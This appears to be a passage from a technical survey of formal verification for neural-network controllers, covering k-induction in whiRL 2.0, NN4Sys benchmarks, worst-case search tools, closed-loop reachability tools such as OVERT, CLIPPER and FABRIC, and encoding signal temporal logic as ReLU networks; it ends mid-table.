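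Some true properties can't be proved by assuming only one good state. For example, the level is never exactly 1.2, but a one-step proof fails because 1.7 leads to 1.2. *k-induction* assumes k good states in a row instead. Suppose the tank can't hold a level above 2. For k = 2, a counterexample would have to be the sequence 2.2, 1.7, 1.2, which starts above that limit, so the query has no solution. A bounded search completes the proof by confirming that neither of the first two levels is ever 1.2. Without the limit, a longer sequence could always start at a higher level, so no k would be enough.

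For liveness, whiRL 2.0 looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere in the state space, none of which is good. For example, suppose the property is "eventually x ≤ 0", with levels in [−1, 1], and two positive levels in a row are possible, such as 0.8 and 0.3, but three are not. Then every path reaches 0 or below within any three consecutive states. This argument also covers infinite paths that never repeat, which the search for loops can miss.

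The tool searches for a violation of length k, then tries a proof by k-induction, and repeats with a larger k if neither succeeds. Amir and colleagues report proofs of two liveness properties of Aurora. The proof that excellent conditions eventually lead to a higher rate took a few seconds at k = 2, and the proof that heavy loss eventually leads to a lower rate took about 4.5 hours at k = 5. They also proved a property of Pensieve under slow downloads in about 20 minutes at k = 1.

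### Two proofs that don't fit

The first Aurora proof contradicts the earlier experiments, in which whiRL found a loop where the rate never rises. Repeating such a loop produces a sequence of bad states of any length, so a proof at k = 2 can't be correct for the same network and property.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two properties. Amir and colleagues write that the first version of whiRL had been unable to verify the properties they proved. This fits "eventually *change* the rate", for which whiRL had found no violation, but not "eventually *raise* the rate", which it had refuted. Their slides list the two properties separately, but their paper's appendix also defines the proved property as a rise in the rate, so the mix-up is an inference.

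Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, rechecked all four Aurora properties with their tool, Reinfier. They agreed with the original results on the first three, and proved that Aurora eventually changes its rate in excellent conditions. But they found a counterexample to the fourth, which showed that the original proof was wrong. Under constant heavy loss, Aurora may never lower its rate. They report that the developers of whiRL confirmed the mistake, and they attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property.

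A sound solver doesn't protect against this kind of error, because it checks only the formula it receives. Yang and colleagues suggest writing properties in a short, readable language that a program translates into solver constraints. Reinfier can also run several verifiers on the same query, but that wouldn't reveal a badly encoded property, because they would all receive the same wrong formula.

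### Searching for a property that does hold

When a property fails, whiRL 2.0 can look for a weaker one that holds. The user marks a bound on an input or output, and the tool adjusts it by binary search, with one verification query per step. For the tank, it could search for the smallest amount that the controller can never drain. It would find that the controller can drain 0.5 but not 0.75, then try 0.625 and continue until it was as close to 0.5 as the user wanted.

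Amir and colleagues call the results invariants, but their algorithms check only what the network outputs for a range of inputs, not whether the next input stays in that range. The results are therefore open-loop bounds, which apply whenever the inputs are in the range. One of them bounds how much Aurora can lower its rate in a single step under excellent conditions. The search took a few seconds.

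In another search, Amir and colleagues looked for the conditions in which Aurora fails to slow down despite heavy loss. They used several copies that they had trained on the same data to a similar average reward. Some copies failed only if the highest recent ratio of sent to arriving packets was at least twice the lowest. For others, only the absolute size of the ratios mattered, a difference that training scores would not have revealed.

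Yang and colleagues' results fit the first pattern. When all ratios were between a lower limit and 100, their Aurora network always slowed down once the lower limit reached about 50, half the upper limit.

Amir and colleagues used whiRL 2.0 to prove a general statement about DeepRM, going beyond the earlier individual counterexamples. They let the inputs for processor and memory use take any value and assumed a queue of five identical jobs. They proved within seconds that DeepRM always prefers starting the second job to waiting. With such a queue, the controller therefore never chooses to wait, even if the cluster is completely full, which shows that the earlier counterexamples were not rare exceptions.

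### What the environment constraints leave out

For Aurora, the transition relation requires the history to shift by one place at each step. The newest entry records the controller's latest choice of rate, but no constraint describes how the network responds to it. The model has no link capacity, packet queue or competing traffic, so Aurora could double its rate at every step and the next observation could still show perfect conditions.

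Such a permissive model keeps proofs valid, but Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that its counterexamples may be false alarms.

The conditions in a property can also make a proof cover very little, as in the Pensieve proof. The size of a chunk equals its download time multiplied by the speed of the connection, and linear constraints can't express a product of two variables. Amir and colleagues therefore assumed that the last eight chunks all took equally long to download, and checked fixed times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. They also fixed the amount of video in the buffer at four seconds. Under these assumptions, they proved only that the highest resolution is never Pensieve's first choice, which is weaker than the original requirement that Pensieve eventually choose the lowest.

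A connection that suddenly slows down falls outside these assumptions, because the recent download times then differ. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) tested Pensieve in its simulated environment and found that when bandwidth drops, it tends to choose resolutions the connection can't sustain.

They consider a full formal model impractical. Such a model of Sage, a more recent congestion controller with 69 inputs, would have to include the operating system's packet timing, the acknowledgements, the queues and the changing link, over hundreds of round trips.

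### NN4Sys: a benchmark for learned system components

Network verifiers could help with more parts of a computer system than these three. Lin, He and colleagues, in *NN4SysBench*, presented a set of test problems from six kinds of component:

| Component | Example of a requirement | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Database index | The predicted position of a record is within a set error | 33,000 to 66,000 |
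| Estimator of how many rows a database query returns | A wider query never gets a lower estimate | 103,000 to 25 million |
| Bloom filter, which tests whether an item is in a set | The rates of wrong answers stay below a limit | 133,000 |
| Congestion control | The rate eventually rises after conditions improve | 600 to 4,100 |
| Video streaming | Better conditions never lead to a lower resolution | 103,000 to 527,000 |
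| Job scheduler | No job starts before the jobs it depends on have finished | 3,000 |

Several of these requirements don't fit the usual form "inputs from this set give outputs in that set". "A wider query never gets a lower estimate" compares two evaluations of a network, and "eventually" involves several. Lin and colleagues handle this by building copies of the network into one network file. A double network with 60 inputs instead of 30 compares two situations for the congestion controller, and a chain with 151 inputs covers a sequence of steps. An ordinary verifier can then treat each as one evaluation of a larger network, as Marabou does with queries from whiRL.

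Lin and colleagues also provide a second version of the set that omits the network operations current verifiers can't process. The annual competition uses the problems, and Kaulen and colleagues list them among the 2025 benchmarks. The results are weak evidence about the original products, because Lin and colleagues retrained the networks and wrote many of the requirements themselves. They describe many of these requirements as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey".

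### Training for proofs and searching for worst cases

Since ordinary training often produces controllers that violate their requirements, some researchers have made verification part of training. *Canopy* (2024) does this for congestion control. A verifier bounds all possible outputs of the controller over a given range of network conditions, and the result feeds into the training objective. The method produces a controller and a certificate that the controller has the desired properties. Controllers trained this way for robustness tolerated measurement noise much better than Orca, the learned controller on which Canopy builds, and kept good average performance. Hè and colleagues object that the constraints are specific to congestion control.

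Their own tool, REGUARD, gives up on proving that a controller is safe and searches for its worst failures instead. Looking for the lowest performance would mostly turn up network outages, where every controller fails. REGUARD therefore maximises *regret*, the gap between the controller's performance and the best performance achievable under the same conditions:

regret = (best achievable reward) − (reward of the learned controller)

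Finding the network conditions with the largest regret is a nested optimisation problem, because calculating regret requires finding the best possible controller under each set of conditions. REGUARD uses reinforcement learning to search for the conditions and approximates the best possible controller by the best of several established hand-written algorithms. It needs no equations for the network because it runs the controllers in the environment used for training.

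Hè and colleagues found conditions in which Pensieve, Sage and the load balancer Park lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. In one case with occasional packet loss, Sage had 94% lower throughput than BBR, a standard algorithm. They then derived simple rules that override the controller in risky states, which reduced these performance losses by 79% to 85% in the first round.

Each scenario found proves that the worst regret is at least as large as the regret in that scenario. A theorem also bounds how much larger it could be, but this bound depends on how close both the outer search and the hand-written algorithms come to the optimum, which is hard to know in practice. Verification, by contrast, can rule out every violation, but only within its model.

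Search also works on controllers that are far too large for whiRL. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) presents LENS, which searches for inputs on which a language model routes traffic or schedules jobs much worse than an optimal solution would. LENS doesn't need the model's weights or source code, and it found large performance gaps that average-case benchmarks had missed.

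A learned controller with a bad worst case may still be better than a hand-written one. *CCLab* (2026) describes a search, run on both learned and traditional congestion controllers, for bandwidth changes that cause long delays and poor use of the link. The learned controllers lost less performance in the worst cases the search found. But some controllers did worse under changes designed against another controller than under those designed against them, so the search had not found the true worst case for every controller.

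## Nonlinear physical systems: from OVERT to CLIPPER

VenMAS and whiRL need an environment that linear constraints can describe, which excludes most physical systems. A pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and a car's change of position depends on its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. Akintunde and colleagues replaced the pendulum's sine with a trained ReLU network, but without a guaranteed limit on how far the two could differ. The tools in this section enclose such functions between proven upper and lower bounds, so a proof that uses the bounds also holds for the original function.

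### Why a car doesn't fit into linear constraints

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks from an annual "friendly competition" for tools that verify closed-loop systems. One of them, Unicycle, is a simple car with a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed s:

- x changes at the rate s·cos θ
- y changes at the rate s·sin θ
- a network with 500 ReLU neurons sets the rates at which θ and s change, and updates them every 0.2 seconds

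The car starts near the point (9.5, −4.5) and has to reach a small region around (0, 0) within 10 seconds.

If the heading were fixed, cos θ would be a constant and the motion would be linear. When both θ and s vary, s·cos θ is a curved surface, and no finite number of flat pieces matches it exactly.

Time causes a second difficulty. The equations give a rate of change at every instant, whereas an encoding as constraints needs a rule that leads from one state to the next. Some tools enclose the whole motion between two control decisions. Others discretise time by the forward Euler method, which multiplies the current rate by the length of the step:

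next x = x + 0.2·s·cos θ

This rule moves the car as if its heading and speed stayed constant for 0.2 seconds. The discretised system therefore differs slightly from the original, and a proof about the discretised system may not hold for the original.

### Pushing sets forward one step at a time

Most tools compute the reachable set step by step. They start from the set of initial states, bound the network's outputs over that set, and apply the equations of motion to obtain a set that contains every possible next state. They then repeat this from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed. If one of them lies inside the goal, every run reaches the goal.

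A tool can lose a lot of precision when it combines the network's output with the motion. In the tank example, the level x starts in [−1, 1], the controller drains u(x), and the next level is x − u(x). Suppose that a network verifier returns the exact range of u, which is [0, 0.5]. A separate analysis of the tank then subtracts this range from [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1], although the true range is [−1, 0.5]. The value −1.5 would require a level of −1 and an open drain at the same time, but the controller never opens the drain at −1. The error grows with each step:

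| Step | True range | Range from separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| 3 | [−1, 0] | [−2.5, 1] |
| 10 | [−1, 0] | [−6, 1] |

The range of u is already exact, so a better network verifier wouldn't help, but passing on how u depends on x does. Bound propagation gave the bound u(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 in an earlier section. Its maximum is 1, which is looser than the exact maximum of 0.5. But it implies that the next level is at least x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2, which is never below −1. Similarly, the bound u(x) ≥ x − (x + 1)/4 implies that the next level is at most (x + 1)/4, which never exceeds 0.5. Together, these two linear bounds give the exact range of the next level, [−1, 0.5], which can't be derived from the range of u alone.

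The four tools in the 2026 competition differ in what they pass between the network and the physical system:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both parts. These are zonotopes with polynomial terms, so they can have curved and non-convex shapes.
- CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network by bound propagation. It combines them with Taylor models of the motion, which consist of a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error.
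- JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion, but bounds the network with ordinary zonotopes.
- immrax combines interval arithmetic or polytopes (shapes with flat sides) with linear bounds on the network. It builds a larger system in which a single trajectory describes bounds on all trajectories of the original.

When a set becomes too loose, these tools can split the initial states into smaller sets and analyse each one separately. CROWN-Reach verified one drone benchmark by splitting its initial states into 1,024 parts.

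### OVERT: straight lines around a curve

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly instead write the network and the motion as one MILP, which encodes that both depend on the same state. This requires piecewise-linear bounds on every curve, which both tools compute with the OVERT algorithm, published by Sidrane and colleagues in 2022.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) explains how OVERT bounds a function of one variable. OVERT first splits the interval wherever the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards. On a piece that bends upwards, straight lines between points on the curve bound it from above, and tangents bound it from below. On a piece that bends downwards, the tangents give the upper bound and the lines between points give the lower bound. OVERT chooses the points to minimize the area between the bounds and the curve.

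The sine curve bends downwards between 0 and π/2. The tangents at the two ends give the upper bounds sin θ ≤ θ and sin θ ≤ 1. The line from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1) gives a lower bound that is up to 0.21 too low. Adding a point at π/4 replaces this line with two and reduces the largest error to 0.07. More points give tighter bounds but need more binary variables.

### Products and polyhedral enclosures

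The term s·cos θ depends on the speed s and the heading θ. OVERTVerify bounds cos θ and adds the product as a relation between variables, which is precise but makes the solver slow. OvertPoly encloses the whole product in advance. It lays a grid over the possible speeds and headings, stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point, and divides the grid into triangles. It then interpolates between the grid points to form one surface of flat triangles below the function and another above it. The space between the surfaces is a *polyhedral enclosure*.

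OvertPoly encloses a sum by adding the stored values. For a product, it multiplies the ranges of the two factors on each grid cell and keeps the weakest bounds wherever cells meet. It can tighten the result with a *McCormick envelope*, a standard set of linear constraints. For z = ab with a and b between 0 and 1, these are z ≥ 0, z ≥ a + b − 1, z ≤ a and z ≤ b. At a = b = 0.5, they restrict z to between 0 and 0.5, whereas multiplying the ranges gives only 0 to 1. Over five steps of Unicycle, this refinement made the final set 56% smaller and raised the running time from 20 to 24 seconds.

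In the MILP, some binary variables select the triangle that contains the current state, and others set each ReLU neuron as active or inactive. OvertPoly minimises and maximises each state variable to get a box that contains all next states. For each variable, it leaves out the equations that don't affect it, which shortened the running time on a cruise-control benchmark from 186 to 12 seconds.

Using a box at every step loses information, even if each box is as small as possible. For example, a square that turns by 45 degrees per step is back where it started after eight steps. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next step starts from that box. After eight steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

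Akinwande and colleagues call this step-by-step method *concrete* reachability. *Symbolic* reachability instead encodes several steps in one MILP with no boxes in between, as bounded model checking does. The solver then has to handle many copies of the network and the enclosures at once. They split the 50 steps of Unicycle into five blocks of ten.

OvertPoly verified Unicycle in 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify in 16,348, though OvertPoly's final box had about 60% more volume. The trade-off between speed and precision was sharper on a modified version of Attitude Control, a benchmark that models a rotating body with six state variables. OVERTVerify exceeded three hours when three steps were combined in one problem, while OvertPoly stayed below three hours with 20. With 20 steps, however, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. CORA failed on Unicycle in these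 tests, probably because of its version or settings. A newer release, run with recursive splitting of the initial states, later verified a discretised Unicycle in 13 seconds.

### CLIPPER: branch-and-bound over a whole run

OvertPoly's integer variables make it slow, and its encoding limits it to ReLU controllers. For single networks, bound propagation with branch-and-bound overcame both problems. *Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, applies this method to closed-loop systems with a tool called CLIPPER.

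CLIPPER first replaces each polyhedral enclosure with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. For the lower bound, it picks a slope and shifts the line down until it lies below the stored lower value at every grid point. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can improve the slope by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLU neurons. For the sine on [0, π/2], the best single line below the grid values at 0, π/4 and π/2 runs from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1) and has an error of 0.21. If CLIPPER splits the interval at π/4, it can use a separate line in each half, which reduces the error to 0.07, the same as OVERT's.

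Next, CLIPPER chains copies of the network and the system dynamics, one for each time step, and treats the chain as one large network. Bound propagation can then relate the state at step 20 directly to the initial state, without computing a box at every step in between. By default, CLIPPER works concretely, computing a box at each step, and uses this symbolic method only at steps where the check fails.

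If the bounds can't settle the property, CLIPPER splits the problem in one of two ways:

- *Enclosure refinement* cuts the range of one state variable at one time step. This can be the initial state or an intermediate one.
- *Neuron splitting* divides the range of one neuron's weighted sum, as verifiers of single networks do.

The tank example shows why it can help to split an intermediate state. After one step, the level x₁ lies in [−1, 0.5]. If x₁ ≤ 0, the drain stays closed and x₂ = x₁. If x₁ ≥ 0, the controller drains everything above the mark and x₂ = 0. Splitting at x₁ = 0 makes the second step linear in each case, without splitting the initial states.

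CLIPPER uses a single score to choose between the two kinds of split. It works backwards from the bound being improved to compute how sensitive that bound is to each state variable and neuron, then splits the one with the greatest influence. In a test limited to 96 cases, allowing splits at intermediate states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, but the runs took 15% to 25% longer.

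The experiments do not show how well neuron splitting works, because CLIPPER never used it on the competition benchmarks. The controllers are small, and most of the error came from the enclosures of the motion. In the first pass over Unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons were undecided.

### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

*Closing the Loop* compares six tools on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, all discretised with the Euler method. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool gave no conclusive result or doesn't support the instance. Where the specification is false, the time is for computing the reachable sets.

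| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 | 984 |
| TORA 2 (false) | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA 3 (false) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Single pendulum (false) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
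| Airplane (false) | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | – | – |
| Attitude Control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 865 | 265 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – | – |

By this count, CLIPPER solves 10 instances, CORA eight, immrax seven, and the other three tools four each. CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller if we count only proofs. CLIPPER certifies six of the eight true specifications and CORA five, and the extra one is Attitude Control.

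CLIPPER's advantage over the two MILP tools is much clearer. It was faster on every instance they support. It was about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly on Unicycle and about 800 times as fast on TORA 1. It also handles smooth activation functions, which the MILP tools do not support, so they cannot be used on seven instances.

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and on both Navigation instances, in which a robot steers around an obstacle. *Closing the Loop* gives CLIPPER's use of boxes as the likely reason. In these systems the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns, so boxes lose precision, as they do with the turning square. CORA's sets can rotate with the vehicle, while CLIPPER needs more splits to compensate. CORA also had the smallest final set on six instances, and CLIPPER on two.

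A separate test used a much larger controller, an emergency braking system that works from camera images. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. But a simple argument about braking distance, which needs no analysis of the network, settles 1,105 of those 1,116, so the network bounds contributed only 11 cells.

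### How the time step changes the question

Discretisation can turn a true specification into a false one. In continuous time, three of the competition's four tools verify both TORA specifications that the table marks as false, as well as the one for the single pendulum. (The fourth, immrax, verifies both TORA specifications.)

No controller could bring the discretised cart in the TORA benchmark to the goal in ten steps. The cart is on a spring, and a rotating weight inside it pushes it slightly. Without the weight, the cart's position p and velocity w move around a circle, because p changes at the rate w and w at the rate −p. An Euler step of length δ follows the tangent instead, which multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + δ²). For δ = 0.5 this factor is about 1.12, so after ten steps the state is about three times as far out as it should be. The weight can change the velocity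 by at most 0.05 per step, which is far too little to correct this.

The same calculation casts doubt on the entry for TORA 1, where position and velocity must stay between −2 and 2. *Closing the Loop* lists 20 steps of one second each. With steps that long, a cart that starts at p = 0.65 and w = −0.65 is at −2.3 or lower after three steps, whatever the controller does. The specification would then be false, although five tools certify it. They probably used steps of 0.1 seconds, the length that Akinwande and colleagues give for this benchmark. If so, the proofs cover two seconds of motion instead of 20.

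In the 2026 competition, the tools analysed the systems in continuous time, apart from VerticalCAS, which has discrete steps by definition. Sasaki and colleagues report these times in seconds:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, stay within bounds | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| TORA, reach goal (sigmoid) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
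| TORA, reach goal (tanh) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Violated |
| Double pendulum, less robust | Unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |
| Airplane | Violated | Violated | Violated | – |
| Attitude Control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown | – |
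| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Cart-pole | 227 (smaller initial set) | Unknown | – | – |

immrax finds a violation for the single pendulum because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For Attitude Control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, while its text describes the benchmark as verified.

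CROWN-Reach does far better here than in the discrete-time comparison. It verifies cruise control, the first TORA specification, Unicycle, both Navigation instances and Quadrotor, none of which its discrete-time version settled. CROWN-Reach has no discrete mode, so the CLIPPER paper's comparison used a version with modified source code, which replaces the enclosure of continuous motion with the Euler rule and keeps the other reachability settings. The four instances this version solved are therefore weak evidence about the original tool. Even CORA, which has a discrete mode, verifies Attitude Control and Quadrotor in continuous time but not in discrete time.

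CLIPPER could not verify the discretised version of Quadrotor, which models a drone with 12 state variables. CORA needed 33 seconds to verify the continuous version, and CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour. CLIPPER may be the strongest of the six tools on discretised systems, but these results don't show that it is the strongest on the physical systems themselves.

The two Navigation controllers show how much the training method can affect CORA's running time. They have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

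The competition also included VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system that VenMAS checked for every combination of three pilot responses. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead used a fixed rule that always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest at that step. Each proof therefore covers only runs that follow the chosen rule. With the second rule, both tools verified the system for an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 22.5 and above. These results agree with those from VenMAS at the two speeds described earlier, and each took less than 0.3 seconds to compute.

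### Working backwards from the goal

Over-approximation errors build up with every forward step, so the last few steps are often the hardest. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by also working backwards from the goal or from the unsafe states.

Suppose the goal for the tank is a level in [−1, 0]. One step forward from [−1, 1] leads to [−1, 0.5]. One step backward from the goal gives the levels that reach it in one step, also [−1, 0.5]. The forward set lies inside the backward set, so every run reaches the goal within two steps.

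When the environment can vary, a backward set can contain either all states that may reach the target or only those guaranteed to reach it. Suppose the tank can leak any amount up to 0.2 per step and the target is [−0.1, 0]. From a level of 0.3, the next level can be anything from −0.2 to 0, so the tank may reach the target but isn't guaranteed to. To prove that a system avoids unsafe states, FABRIC computes a set that includes every state that may reach them, even if it also includes some that can't. To prove that a system reaches a goal, FABRIC computes a set that includes only states guaranteed to reach it, even if it leaves some out.

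FABRIC computes the larger set by solving MILPs for the minimum and maximum of each state variable among the states whose next state can lie in the target. The first enclosures are loose because they must cover the whole operating range. The computed bounds form a box smaller than that range, so FABRIC builds tighter enclosures on the box and repeats the calculation until the improvement is small. On Unicycle, this gave sets over 40 times smaller than those of an earlier tool, in less time.

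To compute the smaller set, one method samples states from the larger set and keeps those that are sure to reach the target. It then fits a box inside the region they span. Sampling doesn't guarantee that the other states in the box also reach the target, so FABRIC runs a forward analysis from the box and accepts it only if all its successors lie in the target.

Akinwande and colleagues compared this strategy with forward analysis by OvertPoly, on retrained controllers of three sizes. For the largest Unicycle controller, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds. With 47 steps forward and three backward, FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the unsafe states. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a run for each, but FABRIC's two runs together took less than half the time for every size of Unicycle controller. On TORA, where forward analysis takes two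 or three seconds, the backward steps made verification three to five times slower. On Attitude Control, FABRIC was about 1.7 times as fast for the unsafe states but slower for the goal.

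## Turning a temporal formula into a neural network

The tools in the previous section check whether every run reaches a goal and whether any run can enter an unsafe set. Many requirements also specify a trigger and a deadline, as in "whenever the car ahead gets too close, the gap must open again within three steps", or an order, as in "visit region A, then region B". Signal temporal logic (STL) can express both kinds, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a popular choice for real-valued signals. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) showed how to turn an STL formula into a ReLU network, so that an ordinary network verifier can check the formula.

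### A number instead of true or false

An STL formula starts from inequalities on the state, such as 0.6 − x ≥ 0, and joins them with "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". The last two come with a time interval, as in "eventually, between 3 and 6 steps from now". On any given run, a formula is true or false, but it also has a *robustness* value. (The robustness of an image classifier, from earlier sections, is a different concept.) The following rules define the value at step k:

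| Formula | Robustness at step k |
|---|---|
| g(x) ≥ 0 | g(xₖ) |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| Always φ, from a to b steps ahead | The smallest value of φ from step k + a to step k + b |
| Eventually φ, from a to b steps ahead | The largest value of φ from step k + a to step k + b |

"Not" reverses the sign, and "φ until ψ" combines minima and maxima.

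A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive, with a larger value meaning a larger margin, and violates it if the robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the run may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, a tank that starts at 1 has the levels 1, 0.5 and 0, so the robustness of "x ≤ 0 within two steps" is the largest of −1, −0.5 and 0, which is 0. The run satisfies this formula but violates the strict version with x < 0, which has the same robustness. The size of the robustness value also depends on how the user writes the inequalities. The inequality 6 − 10x ≥ 0 means the same as 0.6 − x ≥ 0 but gives a value ten times as large.

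### Minima and maxima as ReLU neurons

A single ReLU neuron is enough to compute a minimum:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The minimum of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). If a ≤ b, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is a. Otherwise, it outputs a − b and the result is b. Similarly, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose the requirement for the tank is that x stays at or below 0.6 at steps 1 and 2. Starting from x = 1, the next two levels are 0.5 and 0, so the two inequalities have the values 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The robustness is min(0.1, 0.6) = 0.1 − ReLU(0.1 − 0.6) = 0.1. Other starting levels give:

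| x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | 0.6 − x₁ | 0.6 − x₂ | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

To cover every starting value, we join two copies of the tank's step to the neuron for the minimum. The result is a network with one input, x₀, and one output, the robustness. Proving the requirement now means proving that the output is positive whenever −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, which is an open-loop property of this network. The property holds because the drain never adds water, so the level at step 2 is never above the level at step 1. The level at step 1 is at most 0.5, so the robustness is at least 0.1.

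Hashemi and colleagues call the part that computes the formula STL2NN. It is a neural network whose weights come directly from the formula instead of from training. Its first layer evaluates every inequality at every step. Further layers combine the values in pairs, roughly halving their number each round, so a minimum over 100 steps needs only seven rounds. The part that computes the run is much deeper, because each step adds the layers of the controller and the system model. These layers also copy all earlier states forward, because STL2NN uses them all at the end.

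Their version of the minimum uses four ReLUs to compute ((a + b) − |a − b|)/2. Two of them depend on the sign of a + b, which does not affect which of a and b is smaller. An exact verifier may still split the problem on that sign, so the version with one ReLU and a copied value would be more efficient.

Since each initial state leads to exactly one run, the method has no counterpart to the path quantifiers that VenMAS handles in bounded CTL.

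### The older route: logic in the constraints

Control engineers had already translated STL into mixed-integer constraints, but they used the constraints for control. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) extends work that they first published in 2014. In their method, a solver computes control inputs that make the resulting run satisfy the formula, without using a neural network. The controller applies the first input, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

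They give two encodings. The first assigns each inequality at each step a binary variable z that is 1 exactly when the inequality holds. For an inequality g(x) > 0, the constraints are

- g(x) ≤ M·z − ε
- −g(x) ≤ M(1 − z) − ε

where M is a large constant and ε a small one. Further linear constraints compute "and" and "or" from these variables, and a last one requires the whole formula to be true.

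The second encoding computes the robustness r. When r is the minimum of a and b, the encoding adds binary variables p₁ and p₂, exactly one of which is 1. The constraints r ≤ a and r ≤ b always apply, while p₁ = 1 forces r = a and p₂ = 1 forces r = b. For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, setting p₂ = 1 would require both r = 0.6 and r ≤ 0.1, so p₁ must be 1.

The second encoding lets the solver look for the run with the largest margin, but it can be much slower. Raman and colleagues compared the two on four formulas with 30 time steps. The solver needed at most 0.14 seconds for each of the first three with either encoding. On the fourth, which nests "eventually" inside "eventually", it took 0.22 seconds with the first encoding and 239 seconds with the second. The second encoding was still fast enough for a building's heating system, which had to keep each occupied room above a comfortable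 temperature over 24 half-hour steps. Setting up that problem, which the controller does only once, took 4.1 seconds, and solving it took 0.15 seconds. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022) later made the encoding more efficient.

If a MILP solver receives the network of Hashemi and colleagues, it also needs a binary variable for each undecided ReLU in a minimum. That variable serves the same purpose as p₁ and p₂, so moving the logic into the network doesn't remove the choice between a and b. But it allows the use of star sets and bound propagation, which work on networks and not on arbitrary constraints, and these can sometimes settle the choice in advance. In the tank example, the neuron for the minimum is always inactive because x₂ never exceeds x₁.

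But keeping the formula outside the network can make it easier to split the problem into parts. A run violates "x ≤ 0.6 at steps 1 and 2" if x₁ > 0.6 *or* x₂ > 0.6, and a verifier can check these two cases separately. A run violates "x ≤ 0 at some step from 0 to 2" if all three levels are positive, so this formula adds no binary variables. In control, the solver looks for a run that satisfies the formula, so "and" and "always" are the easy cases instead. Raman and colleagues prove that formulas built only from these two operators and linear inequalities need no integer variables.

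### Two ways to check the network

For ReLU controllers, Hashemi and colleagues pass the combined network to a verifier based on star sets. Its exact mode computes the true range of the robustness, but the number of sets can grow exponentially. Its approximate mode returns a wider range in less time. The system model must be linear or a ReLU network. In the table, the layer counts are for the run and the formula, and times are in seconds.

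| Requirement | Steps | Layers | Exact range | Time | Approximate range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
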